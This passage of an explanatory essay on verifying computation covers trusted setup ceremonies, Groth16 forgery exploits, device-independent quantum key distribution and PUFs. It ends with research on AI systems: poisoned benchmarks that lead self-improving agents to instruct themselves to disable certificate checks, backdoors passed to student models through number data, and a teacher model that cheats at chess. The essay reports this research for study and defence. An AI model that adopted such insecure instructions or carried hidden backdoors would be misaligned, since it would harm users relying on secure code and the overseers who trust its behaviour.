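A hash lets A use the results of earlier tests. A laboratory can test one copy of the model, and A can then confirm that B is running the same weights. But the laboratory can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, and whoever trained the model could have given it a backdoor that responds to just one of them.

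A can get a firmer guarantee by limiting what B can do. P could hold A's data, show B only the parts it needs, and let out only answers in a fixed format. A's company can read P, so P's hash would then give A some assurance about what can leave the machine, whatever B tries. The strength of this guarantee depends on the format. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of A's data, while a reply of several pages could contain whole passages of it.

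## Trusted setup ceremonies and the one-honest-participant assumption

Remote attestation requires A to trust the maker of B's chip. If A only needs to know that B calculated something correctly, B can instead prove the result, as Zebra's prover does. But Zebra's verifier has to send the prover random challenges. Newer proofs called SNARKs replace that exchange with one short message that anyone can check later. Cryptocurrencies use SNARKs heavily. In Zcash, for example, a payer can prove that a payment is valid without revealing the amount or the people involved.

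The shortest of these proofs need public parameters computed from a secret number, usually written τ (tau). Anyone who learns τ can forge proofs. A trusted setup is a procedure for creating the parameters and then destroying the secret.

### Why the proofs need a secret

Zebra's prover has to send its formula before it sees the verifier's random number. If the prover and verifier don't exchange messages, the random number, called τ, must exist in advance, and the prover must be able to use it without knowing it. The setup therefore publishes τ, τ², τ³ and so on in a disguised form that people can calculate with but can't read.

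One way to disguise a number is to raise 2 to that power and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If τ is 105, the disguised τ is 18 and the disguised τ² is 8. With large enough numbers, nobody knows a practical way to recover the original number from the remainder. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, but the principle is the same.

Suppose a prover has to commit to the formula x² + x by publishing its disguised value at x = τ. Multiplying disguised numbers adds the numbers underneath, so the prover calculates 8 × 18 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6. In a full-sized system, another formula would almost certainly give a different result, and a prover who doesn't know τ can't search for an exception. Someone who knows that τ is 105 can immediately find one, such as 106x, because 106 × 105 = 105² + 105. That person could publish 6 and later claim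 that it stood for either formula.

This ability breaks every SNARK that relies on the commitments. According to Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, it would have let the holder of the secret create counterfeit Zcash coins, but not steal other people's coins or see their payments.

### A ceremony with three people

One person could generate τ and promise to delete it, but nobody can prove in any ordinary way that no other copy exists. Several people can instead contribute a secret factor each. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cho need only two powers of τ and use the same disguise as above:

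| Participant | Secret factor | Disguised τ | Disguised τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 2 |
| Ann | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Cho | 7 | 18 | 8 |

Each person raises the disguised τ to the power of their factor, and the disguised τ² to the power of the square of their factor. Ben, for example, works out 8⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16. The final τ is 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, but none of the three knows it.

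If Ben and Cho keep their factors, they know that τ is 35 times Ann's factor. With numbers this small, they could find her factor by trying powers of 2 until they reached the 8 she published, since 2³ = 8. In a real ceremony the factors have about 77 digits, which makes this search infeasible. If Ann chose her factor at random and deleted it, τ stays unknown even if everyone else cheated. The one-honest-participant assumption is that at least one participant did the same as Ann.

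Cho could try to get around this by ignoring Ben's numbers and starting again from 2, so that she alone would know τ. She could also use a factor of 0, which would wipe out everyone's contribution. *SoK* (Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, 2025) describes the proof that each participant must supply to prevent both kinds of cheating. It shows that the participant knows the factor linking the old numbers to the new ones, that the new numbers are still successive powers, and that the factor isn't 0. Cho couldn't provide it after starting again, because she wouldn't know the factor that turns Ben's numbers into hers.

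Anyone can check the powers with a pairing, an operation that takes two disguised numbers and gives a disguised version of their product. Pairing τ with itself must give the same result as pairing τ² with 1.

Many ceremonies end with a public random number that nobody could have known in advance, so that the last participant can't steer the result. *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) gives the example of a number derived from a Bitcoin block that the organizers chose before it existed.

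### Six people in 2016

Wang and colleagues distinguish a setup protocol from a setup ceremony. The protocol is the mathematics, which usually comes with a security proof. The ceremony is particular people carrying out the protocol on particular computers, which the proof doesn't cover.

Zcash held one of the first ceremonies in October 2016, using an earlier protocol based on the same assumption. Zooko Wilcox, head of the company behind the currency, took part and chose five other people he trusted. They used new computers that had never been online, removed the wireless hardware, and passed messages on write-once DVDs. Fortune (2022) revealed that one participant, who had used the name John Dobbertin, was Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked the agency's secrets.

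Another participant, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, did his part while driving through a remote area of British Columbia and afterward burned the computer's components with a propane torch, as CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater* describes. Todd later became one of the ceremony's harshest critics. He explains in *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing* that all six participants had started their computers from the same DVD image, which contained hundreds of megabytes of unaudited, prebuilt Linux binaries. The organizers had also built the ceremony's software with a Rust compiler released only the day before.

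Some people tried to reproduce the build, but it contained a broken link. The build script also asked for the latest stable Rust compiler instead of naming a version, so a later attempt would use a different one. okTurtles (2016) had already warned that a corrupted build tool, like the one in Thompson's attack, could compromise every participant. The corrupted program could have picked factors the attacker could predict, without sending anything out of the isolated computers.

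Wilcox admitted that he couldn't prove the ceremony was genuine. All six participants could have staged it, video recordings included, and kept their secrets.

### Ethereum's 141,416 contributions

The Ethereum blockchain needed parameters for the KZG commitments described above, and it opened its ceremony to almost anyone. The ceremony collected 141,416 contributions in 208 days between January and August 2023. The Ethereum Foundation says many of them came from people who contributed more than once under different addresses, so the number of participants is unknown but smaller than the number of contributions. The repeats did no harm, because a repeated contribution can't undo an honest one.

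If each participant independently has a 90% chance of being dishonest or hacked, the chance that all six fail in a ceremony like Zcash's is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. For 1,000 participants, it is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. With that many participants, almost all the remaining risk is common-cause failure.

The contributors could share a weakness in several ways:

- **Client software.** People could contribute through a web page, where a fault could affect everyone who used it. Others ran separately written programs, and Wang and colleagues count ten implementations in all. But of the seven command-line programs that the Ethereum Foundation lists, four used the same cryptographic library, blst.
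- **Random number generators.** If an attacker can predict the factors, it doesn't help that their owners deleted them. A generator sabotaged in the way Becker and colleagues described would produce such factors.
- **Deletion.** Bottinelli notes that compilers have been known to remove instructions for erasing a secret from memory, because the program never uses that memory again.
- **The coordinator.** The server that passes the numbers along can turn contributors away, or fail. It can't work out their factors from the numbers it handles.

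Ethereum accepted 14 special contributions partly to reduce these risks. The participants drew randomness from sources such as exploding chemicals, lightning and a dog eating its dinner, and some used isolated computers or wrote their own software. If even one of these contributions was sound, a flaw in the web page wouldn't have revealed τ.

Other projects took less care. Wang and colleagues found more than 40 ceremonies, all of which relied on a central coordinator. Many required contributors to run the organizers' code, and some no longer have the records outsiders would need to check what happened.

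### Veil and Foom skip the second phase

In February 2026 people took money from two cryptocurrency services that had not finished their setup. Both used Groth16, a popular proof system whose setup has two phases. The first phase creates powers of τ that many projects can share. The second adapts them to one computation, and each participant multiplies a parameter called δ by a secret factor.

zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that the setup software, snarkjs, gives δ the same starting value as another parameter, γ. The second phase is supposed to change δ. Neither service ran it, so γ and δ stayed equal.

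A Groth16 proof consists of three disguised numbers, A, B and C. The verifier uses pairings to check that the numbers underneath satisfy this equation:

A × B = α × β + X × γ + C × δ

X depends on the public part of the claim, such as who should receive the money, and α and β come from the setup. If γ = δ, the last two terms add up to (X + C) × γ. A forger can choose C = −X, which makes this sum zero, and use α and β from the public parameters as A and B. The equation then becomes α × β = α × β, whatever the claim. For example, with α = 3, β = 4, X = 7 and γ = δ = 5, it becomes 12 = 12 + 35 − 35. The forger can do this with the disguised numbers, without knowing the values they hide.

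With a proper setup, the forger would need C = −X × γ ÷ δ to cancel the terms. That requires knowing the ratio of γ to δ, which is secret as long as one participant in the second phase deleted their factor.

Veil Cash, a private payment service, was attacked first. Someone made 29 false withdrawals of 0.1 ether each, which DefiLlama valued at about $5,700 in total. The security firm Decurity rescued another 2.025 ether, and the attacker later returned the rest, so Veil recovered everything. Rekt News' *Default Settings* reports that a firm had audited Veil's code, but the audit did not cover the faulty verifier.

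A few days later, two parties used the same method to take $2.26 million from Foom, a lottery. Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* reports that Decurity took most of it to keep it from thieves, returned $1.84 million and received a $100,000 fee. A hacker called duha kept about $320,000, because Foom had publicly offered that money to anyone who could take it. The episode therefore cost Foom about $420,000.

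The second phase had no participants, however many honest people took part in the first. Unlike a secretly kept factor, this failure was visible from the start to anyone who compared two public numbers. After the attacks, the security company Dedaub searched many blockchains for verifiers with the same fault and found none holding significant funds.

### A flaw that honesty couldn't prevent

Zcash's 2016 ceremony had a different problem, which six honest participants and perfect software would not have prevented. In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash company, discovered an error in the published design of the proof system. Gabizon (2019) explains in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that the parameters included extra numbers that should have stayed secret, which allowed anyone with one valid proof to turn it into a proof of a different claim.

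Each proof includes a pair of numbers, the second of which must equal the first multiplied by a secret. Provers can build such pairs only by combining pairs from the public parameters. Those parameters should have included pairs only for the private part of a claim, but the design also supplied pairs for the public part. Suppose a genuine proof has the public value 5, and a cheat wants to change it to 2. The cheat uses the extra pairs to add the missing 3 to the private part of the proof. The total stays the same, so the verifier accepts.

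The participants had calculated the extra numbers because the protocol told them to. The company had then published the ceremony's records, including those numbers, so that outsiders could check them. It later quietly removed the records, and only four people knew of the flaw until an upgrade fixed it in October 2018, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). The company announced the flaw in February 2019. Nobody has found evidence that anyone exploited it, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, because the currency hides the amounts people pay.

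### Setups without a secret

A transparent setup avoids the problem of deletion because nobody ever holds a secret. The designers hash a public phrase to get the constants they need. Some number still links any two of those constants, as 6 links 2 and 18 in the example above (2⁶ leaves a remainder of 18). But the hash function produces the constants without using that number, so nobody learns it.

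Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006, shows why the origin of constants matters. It uses two constants, P and Q, and anyone who knows how they are related can predict its output. In a simplified version that works modulo 23, the generator has a hidden state s, outputs Qˢ and takes Pˢ as its next state. If Q = 2, P = 18 and s = 3, the output is 8 and the next state is 13. Somebody who knows that P = Q⁶ can raise the output to the sixth power to get 13, and then compute all later outputs.

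Whoever chose P and Q could have started with the link and calculated one constant from the other, and other people can't tell from the constants whether that happened. Even a reviewer who read every line of the generator's code, or proved that it followed the standard, wouldn't learn whether somebody knew the link. If the designers had derived both constants from a public phrase, that would have been strong evidence that nobody knew the link.

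Transparent proof systems have a cost, usually in the size of the proof:

| System | Setup | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | secret, with a new second phase for each computation | 128 bytes |
| PLONK | secret, but reusable for many computations | about 500 bytes |
| Supersonic | transparent | about 10,000 bytes for a million logic gates |

The figure for PLONK comes from Sefranek's *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK*. Some transparent systems have shorter proofs than Supersonic but take much longer to check. Wang and colleagues list as an open problem a transparent commitment scheme with both small proofs and fast checking, whatever the size of the computation. An extra 10 kilobytes per proof matters on a blockchain, where thousands of computers store and check every proof, but would hardly matter to two agents exchanging a single one.

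A transparent setup doesn't prevent mistakes elsewhere. Zcash adopted one in 2022 for Orchard, a new part of its currency. On May 29, 2026, the security engineer Taylor Hornby used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find a missing check in Orchard that would have allowed unlimited counterfeiting. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) calls earlier use of the flaw unlikely but says that cryptography alone can't rule it out.

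Zcash replaced Orchard in July with a formally verified system and restricted the old one to withdrawals, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). No more coins can leave Orchard than legitimately entered it, which protects the total supply. But if a counterfeiter withdrew first, some honest owners would be unable to withdraw all their coins.

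### Whether one honest participant is enough

People who didn't take part in a ceremony still have to trust at least one participant's intentions, but they don't have to know whose. A conspiracy needs every participant, and any of them can ruin it by deleting their secret number without telling the others.

Participants can avoid relying on one another's honesty. If a participant contributes a random factor and deletes it, τ is safe from everyone else, provided the participant's own computer worked properly. Some systems also let a newcomer add a factor years later, but it protects only people who switch to the updated parameters.

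If only A has to be convinced, A doesn't need a ceremony and can choose τ alone and send B the parameters. B can't forge a proof without τ, and A could use τ only to fool itself. B should check that the parameters are well formed, because Wang and colleagues warn that malformed ones can leak some of the prover's private data. Neither side relies on a third party to delete anything, but A still needs a computer that generates τ unpredictably and doesn't leak it to B.

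## Device-independent cryptography and keys drawn from physics

The random number generator that Becker and colleagues sabotaged passed NIST's tests even though its maker could predict its output. Better tests of the output wouldn't solve this, because a device could always be playing back stored numbers. But a test can rule this out if A and B each have a device, because some patterns in the devices' combined outputs can't come from anything stored or calculated in advance.

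Cryptographers call a method device-independent if its security rests on such measured patterns rather than on trust in the quantum devices' inner workings. The main use so far is quantum key distribution, which gives two parties a shared secret key for encrypting messages. Here A and B cooperate, and the adversary is an outsider, possibly the company that made both devices. The key does not show A which program B is running.

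### The CHSH game

The usual test is a game named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. In each round, A's device receives a random bit x and B's device receives a random bit y. Each device outputs one bit, and no signal can pass between them during the round. The devices win if their outputs match, except when x and y are both 1, in which case the outputs must differ.

Suppose both devices follow instructions fixed in advance. Let a0 and a1 be the outputs of A's device for x = 0 and x = 1, and b0 and b1 those of B's device. To win every round, they need:

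```
x = 0, y = 0:   a0 = b0
x = 0, y = 1:   a0 = b1
x = 1, y = 0:   a1 = b0
x = 1, y = 1:   a1 differs from b1
```

The first three lines make all four outputs equal, which contradicts the fourth. Fixed instructions can therefore win at most 75% of the time. Switching between sets of instructions at random doesn't help, since no set does better than 75%. Physicists convert the winning share w into a score, S = 8w − 4, so the limit for fixed instructions is S = 2.

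Entangled particles can exceed this limit. For a suitably prepared pair of photons, measurements at two angles give matching results with probability cos²(difference between the angles). Suppose A's device measures at 0° when x = 0 and 45° when x = 1, and B's measures at 22.5° when y = 0 and −22.5° when y = 1. When x and y are both 1, the angles are 67.5° apart and the results differ 85.4% of the time. In the other three cases, the angles are 22.5° apart and the results match 85.4% of the time. The score is then 2√2 (about 2.83), the most that quantum theory allows.

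### What the maker can know

Suppose the maker could predict both a0 and a1, the outputs A's device would give for x = 0 and x = 1. If a0 and a1 are equal, then when y = 1, B's device must match that value if x = 0 and differ from it if x = 1. It doesn't receive x, so it loses half of those rounds. If a0 and a1 are different, it loses half of the rounds where y = 0 for the same reason. Either way, the devices win at most 75% of the time. A score above 2 therefore means that nobody, including the maker, could have predicted all of A's outputs.

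A maker could still know some of them. To reach a score of 2.64, for example, it could use fixed instructions in 23% of rounds and entanglement in the rest. *Device-independent quantum key distribution secure against collective attacks* (Pironio, Acín and colleagues, 2009) describes a better attack, which uses the weakest entanglement that can produce the observed score. At 2.64, this attack gives the maker about 0.36 bits of information on each output bit, and the paper proves that no attack of the same general kind does better.

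A and B also have to correct the mistakes in their keys by exchanging public messages, which reveal something too. If a fraction Q of their bits disagree, the number of secret bits they get from each entangled pair in a very long run is

r = 1 − h(Q) − h((1 + √((S/2)² − 1)) / 2)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about an event of probability p. The h(Q) term is the cost of correcting errors and the last term is what the maker could know. At S = 2 the last term equals 1, leaving no key, and at S = 2√2 it is 0. If the same random noise causes the errors and lowers the score, the key disappears at an error rate of 7.1%. With trusted devices the limit is 11%.

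Artur Ekert linked secret keys to such tests in 1991. In *Quantum Cryptography with Imperfect Apparatus*, Mayers and Yao (1998) designed a photon source that users could check even if their testing devices were not built to specification. In *No Signalling and Quantum Key Distribution*, Barrett, Hardy and Kent (2005) proved a key secure even against an attacker who could violate quantum theory, as long as signals can't travel faster than light. However, their protocol tolerated no noise and yielded only one secret bit from many uses of the devices.

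The formula above comes from *Device-independent security of quantum cryptography against collective attacks* (Acín, Brunner and colleagues, 2007) and covers attacks that treat every round alike. Real devices might remember earlier rounds and change their behavior, but *Simple and tight device-independent security proofs* (Arnon-Friedman, Renner and Vidick, 2016) shows that such memory gives an attacker almost no advantage in a long enough run.

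### From 1.5 million pairs to 95,884 bits

At Oxford, Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues produced the first key of this kind (*Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem*, 2021). They held two strontium ions (charged atoms) in separate traps about two meters apart. Each ion emitted a photon into an optical fiber. When a station between the traps detected both photons in the right way, the ions became entangled and a round could begin.

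Waiting for that signal closes a well-known gap. If a device is allowed to give no output sometimes, its maker can program it to do so in rounds it would lose, which makes the score on the remaining rounds falsely high. According to *The future of secure communications* (2025), a standard version of the protocol works only if the devices detect more than 92.4% of particles. The Oxford team caught about 2% of the photons, but it measured the ions, which gave a result every time, so lost photons only slowed the experiment.

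In a trial run the team measured S = 2.677 and Q = 1.44%, for which the formula gives 0.58 bits per pair. For the real run it planned more cautiously, with S = 2.64 and Q = 1.8%. That gives 0.51 bits per pair, or about 760,000 bits from 1.5 million pairs. The final key had 95,884 bits. The team's published formulas account for the difference roughly as follows:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Randomness guaranteed by a score of 2.64 | 956,000 |
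| Setting the pass mark at 2.60 | −75,000 |
| Error-correction message | −297,000 |
| B's results in the test rounds | −76,000 |
| Allowance for limited data | −412,000 |
| Final key | 96,000 |

The pass mark had to be below the expected score, or honest devices might have failed through bad luck. The error-correction message was about 61,000 bits longer than the theoretical minimum to make sure the correction worked. The next deduction arises because the proof first counts both sides' results in the test rounds and then has to remove B's.

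The largest loss of key comes from estimating the score for all 1.5 million rounds from the 5% that tested it. The team wanted at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of an insecure key, so it had to allow for very unlikely runs of luck. This allowance grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a longer experiment would lose a smaller share of its key.

A and B also needed a shared secret to begin with, partly to prove that their messages came from each other. The Oxford protocol started with 1.2 million shared bits and used up only 256 of them. It could reuse the rest, but somebody still has to deliver the first secret.

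### Longer links

Two other experiments, one published alongside the Oxford result and one in 2026, covered longer distances:

| Experiment | Link | Pairs | Time | S | Q | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadlinger and colleagues | 2 m apart | 1.5 million | 7.9 hours | 2.68 in the trial run | 1.4% in the trial run | 95,884 bits |
| Munich, 2022 | 400 m apart | 3,342 | 75 hours | 2.58 | 7.8% | too few pairs |
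| Hefei, 2026 | 11 km of fiber | 1.2 million | 624 hours | 2.61 | 2.9% | about 135,300 bits, estimated |

In *A device-independent quantum key distribution system for distant users* (2022), Zhang, van Leent and colleagues entangled rubidium atoms in two buildings in Munich. They used two settings instead of one to generate key bits, which raised the tolerable error rate from 7.1% to 8.2%. If run indefinitely, their link could yield 0.07 secret bits per entangled pair. But it made only one pair every 82 seconds, and they calculated that a usable key would take at least 175,000 pairs, or more than five months of operation.

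Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, needed one detected photon to entangle two atoms, where the earlier experiments needed two. They also converted the photons to a wavelength that travels better through fiber. With 11 kilometers of fiber, they estimated that their 26 days of data would yield about 17 kilobytes of key, with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. They found positive key rates for fibers of up to 100 kilometers, but only when assuming an infinitely long run. The fiber was on spools and both atoms were in the same laboratory, so the experiment tested fiber losses but not the difficulties of running two distant sites.

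*Quantum-secure Internet expands to citywide scale* (Dumé, 2026) quotes an outside physicist, Carlos Sabín, who thinks secure links between cities are still a long way off because the error rate rose from 3% at 11 kilometers to over 7% at 100 kilometers.

### Leaks and predictable settings

All these results assume that quantum theory is correct, that no secrets leave the laboratories, that the settings x and y are random and private, and that the ordinary computers work as specified.

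A device with a hidden radio could play the CHSH game perfectly and broadcast every output, so no score can show whether a laboratory leaks. Nadlinger and colleagues therefore moved each ion out of the focus of its lens before measuring it, which cut its connection to the fiber by a factor of more than 10,000. They estimated that the light still escaping could reveal at most 0.025 bits per pair, compared with the 0.064 bits of key they obtained from each pair. They took no special measures against leaks through the laser beams that entered each trap.

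If the maker can predict x and y, it can store winning outputs in both devices and produce any score it likes. The Oxford team took its settings from a commercial random number generator and checked that the numbers passed standard statistical tests, but a sabotaged generator could also pass them. A and B therefore need some randomness they already trust before they can use untrusted devices to generate more.

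### Memory attacks

Even a well-shielded device can leak if its owners use it twice. Barrett, Colbeck and Kent (2013), in *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography*, describe devices that work properly on the first day but store all their inputs and outputs. On the second day A's device replaces a few of its outputs with bits of the first day's key. A announces some of the outputs so that B can calculate the score, and the maker reads the old key bits from the announcement. If the device does this rarely enough, the damage to the score looks like ordinary noise.

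A device can also leak part of the old key just by when it fails. The maker programs it to read that part as a number N and make the protocol fail on day N + 2, so 0101, which is 5 in binary, causes a failure on day 7. Leaking ten bits this way could take almost three years, but A and B can't detect the leak until it has happened.

The obvious remedy is to destroy the devices after one use or lock them away. Barrett and colleagues consider this costly and often impractical, and examine four others:

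| Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Only B supplies the particles and announces outputs, and no signals reach B's measuring device from outside | Leaks programmed in advance, and timed failures |
| Encrypt the announced outputs | Timed failures, and leaks to a dishonest partner |
| Also give each side several devices, and shorten the key so that it survives the exposure of one device's data | Leaks to a dishonest partner |
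| Keep secret the rule that turns outputs into a key | The unprocessed outputs leak over time, so lasting secrecy depends on the original shared secret |

The dishonest partner is a problem for anyone who deals with many people. Suppose A is a shop, and a customer sends it a credit card number encrypted with Monday's key. On Tuesday the maker poses as another customer and runs the protocol with A. Encrypting the announcements doesn't help, because the maker is now their intended recipient. Barrett and colleagues found no complete defense against this, and they only conjecture that the third remedy works between two fixed partners. *Quantum Complementarity Approach to Device-Independent Security* (2021) still listed a complete solution to memory attacks as an open problem.

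### The ordinary computers

In the Oxford experiment, personal computers and reprogrammable chips stored the settings and results and calculated the final key. Nadlinger and colleagues assumed that these worked correctly, which is reasonable in their own laboratory. But a hardware trojan in one of the processors could copy the finished key into a later network message without affecting the score. The compilers, operating systems and foundries behind those computers therefore stay in the trusted computing base. Device independence removes only the quantum hardware, and only if the shielding around it works.

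Curty and Lo (2017), in *Foiling covert channels and malicious classical post-processing units in quantum key distribution*, say that trust in the classical post-processing computers is very hard to justify. They propose splitting the secrets among several quantum devices and several computers on each side, which also counters memory attacks. In a simple split, one computer holds 1011, another holds 0110, and the key is 1101, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither computer alone can reveal anything about the key.

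Using several computers replaces trust in one with the assumption that not too many are corrupt. If all their processors come from the same foundry, a common-cause failure could still expose everything. Some device also has to handle the message before encrypting it.

### Physical unclonable functions

Ordinary chips can also draw keys from physics, and much more cheaply. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny differences between transistors that the foundry can't control. One common type uses memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on which of its two halves is slightly stronger. The pattern differs from chip to chip, and most cells settle the same way every time. A few are nearly balanced and vary, so the chip stores error-correction data to recover the same key at each start. The key disappears when the power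 goes off, which makes it harder to steal than a stored key.

Other PUFs take an input, called a challenge, and give a different response to each one. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a series of stages, often 64. Each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals swap paths at one stage, and the response records which signal arrives first. Nobody could write down the responses to all 2⁶⁴ challenges, but the difference in arrival times is approximately a simple sum:

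D = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆₅c₆₅

The w's depend on the delays in that particular chip, and each c is +1 or −1, which anyone can work out from the challenge. An attacker therefore only has to estimate 65 numbers. In 2010 Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues did this with standard machine learning. In their simulations, a few thousand recorded responses were enough to predict new ones with 99% accuracy. Designers then combined several arbiter circuits, and attackers learned to model many of those designs too.

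Memory-cell PUFs avoid this attack as long as the pattern stays inside the chip, but they can be cloned despite their name. In 2013, researchers in Berlin read the pattern from one chip and used a focused ion beam to alter a second chip until it produced the same pattern.

To use a PUF, somebody must first record its responses, or certify a public key derived from it, while a known party holds the chip. A later check shows that it is the same chip. This would catch a courier who swapped chip C for another, if the recording or certification happened before shipping. It gives no evidence that the design is trustworthy, because a chip with a trojan has random variations too.

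The PUF could also be a fake. A foundry could leave out the race between signals and have the chip compute each response by encrypting the challenge with a secret key that the foundry knows. The responses would look random and would differ between chips, but the foundry could predict them all. No statistic calculated from a PUF's responses can rule this out the way the CHSH score can for quantum devices, so the owner would have to open the chip and inspect the circuit.

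## AI systems that build software and their own successors

If an AI agent writes a program, people can still read the source code or check a proof that it is correct. The agent itself is harder to check, because nobody can read its model's weights like source code. The nearest thing a model has to source code is its training data, the training program and the random numbers that program used. But repeating the training on different hardware usually gives slightly different weights, so an outsider usually can't verify the model by retraining it and comparing hashes of the weights.

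Models also help make their successors. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes much of the code for its own later versions, with people reviewing it. Developers also train new models on text that older models produced. A fault in one generation could therefore reach the next through code or data.

### Poisoned benchmarks

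Roesner and Kohno tested whether an attacker could corrupt agents that rewrite themselves. They used three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. In all three, the language model stays fixed while the agent changes the instructions, tools and code around it. The attacker controls only the benchmark, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. Each generation of the agent attempts the benchmark and then uses the record of its attempts to improve itself.

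The most successful poisoned benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching data over HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections. A program normally checks the server's certificate so that an impostor can't pose as the server and read or change the data. Every test server used a certificate it had signed itself, which a normal check rejects, so an agent could pass only by turning the check off. A clean version of the benchmark differed only in that its certificates were valid.

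After several generations, each evolved agent wrote three solutions to each of ten new tasks. These tasks involved public websites with valid certificates and gave the agents no reason to turn off the certificate check.

| System | Model | Insecure solutions after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
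| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs |

Agents that evolved on the clean benchmark always left certificate checks on. In Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 had written itself an instruction to disable them by the second or third generation. The contaminated agents also wrote insecure code for larger tasks where HTTPS was incidental, such as looking up a city's coordinates. In these tasks, 10 to 15 of every 15 solutions were insecure, depending on the agent and the wording.

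The Darwin Gödel Machine results don't show that the original system is vulnerable. The system's standard prompt asks for general improvements rather than task-specific fixes, and in early trials the system never wrote the code-producing tools that the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno therefore changed the prompt to encourage such tools, which a real attacker could not have done. Even then, gpt-oss-120b wrote an insecure tool in one run but never used it, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that left the check on by default. Sonnet 4.5 did fail in the other two systems, which suggests that a model's safe behavior in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

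A committee of three AI reviewers must approve each change in SICA. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed turning off the check. In the Sonnet run, the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

Early trials with four other flaws, including a missing access check and a backdoor that released sensitive data on a keyword, were much less promising. The models tended to treat the backdoor as a peculiarity of one program. By contrast, code that disables certificate checks is familiar and causes no visible errors when the certificate is valid. Roesner and Kohno used these lessons to design a benchmark that taught agents to skip the signature check on web login tokens. It led to insecure code in 43 of 48 solutions from the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, 15 of 48 from SICA and 35 of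 48 from Hyperagents.

They also took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other benchmarks:

| Later benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the certificate tasks | 28 of 30 insecure | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark, with a certificate task added | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Benchmark designed to penalize this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

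Only the last benchmark helped, and designing it required knowing what the flaw was. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction completely.

Thompson's compiler reliably copied its malicious code into its successors, but the poisoned agents had no such mechanism. Their bad instructions survived because each generation started with the previous one's files and the clean tasks didn't penalize agents for keeping the instructions. A careful reviewer could have found the instructions, since they were in readable text. But a language model can apply an instruction to tasks the attacker never foresaw, while Thompson's code had to match exact lines. The attacker also doesn't need access to the agent, though success depends on a model and prompts the attacker doesn't control.

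### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Training data can carry a trait that no reader would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor can spread in the same way. They trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Student models that learned from 90,000 of the teachers' number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for other prompts. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next number, which carry more information than the numbers themselves. With the numbers alone, a student needed 4.5 million sequences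 and reached at most 17%. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

This resembles Thompson's attack more closely than the poisoned benchmarks do, because the backdoor passes to the next model through material that looks clean. But it seems to work only if teacher and student start from the same base model, the general-purpose model that developers adapt. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student's accuracy at letter counting rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron student scored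 9.5%, about the same as without the teacher, although it reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the student's standing instructions changed after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA, so their results don't show whether backdoors would still spread when all the weights are trained. For now, the evidence shows that backdoors can spread this way, but not how often they would in commercial training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that blocked such transfers without harming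 the student's performance on its intended task.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

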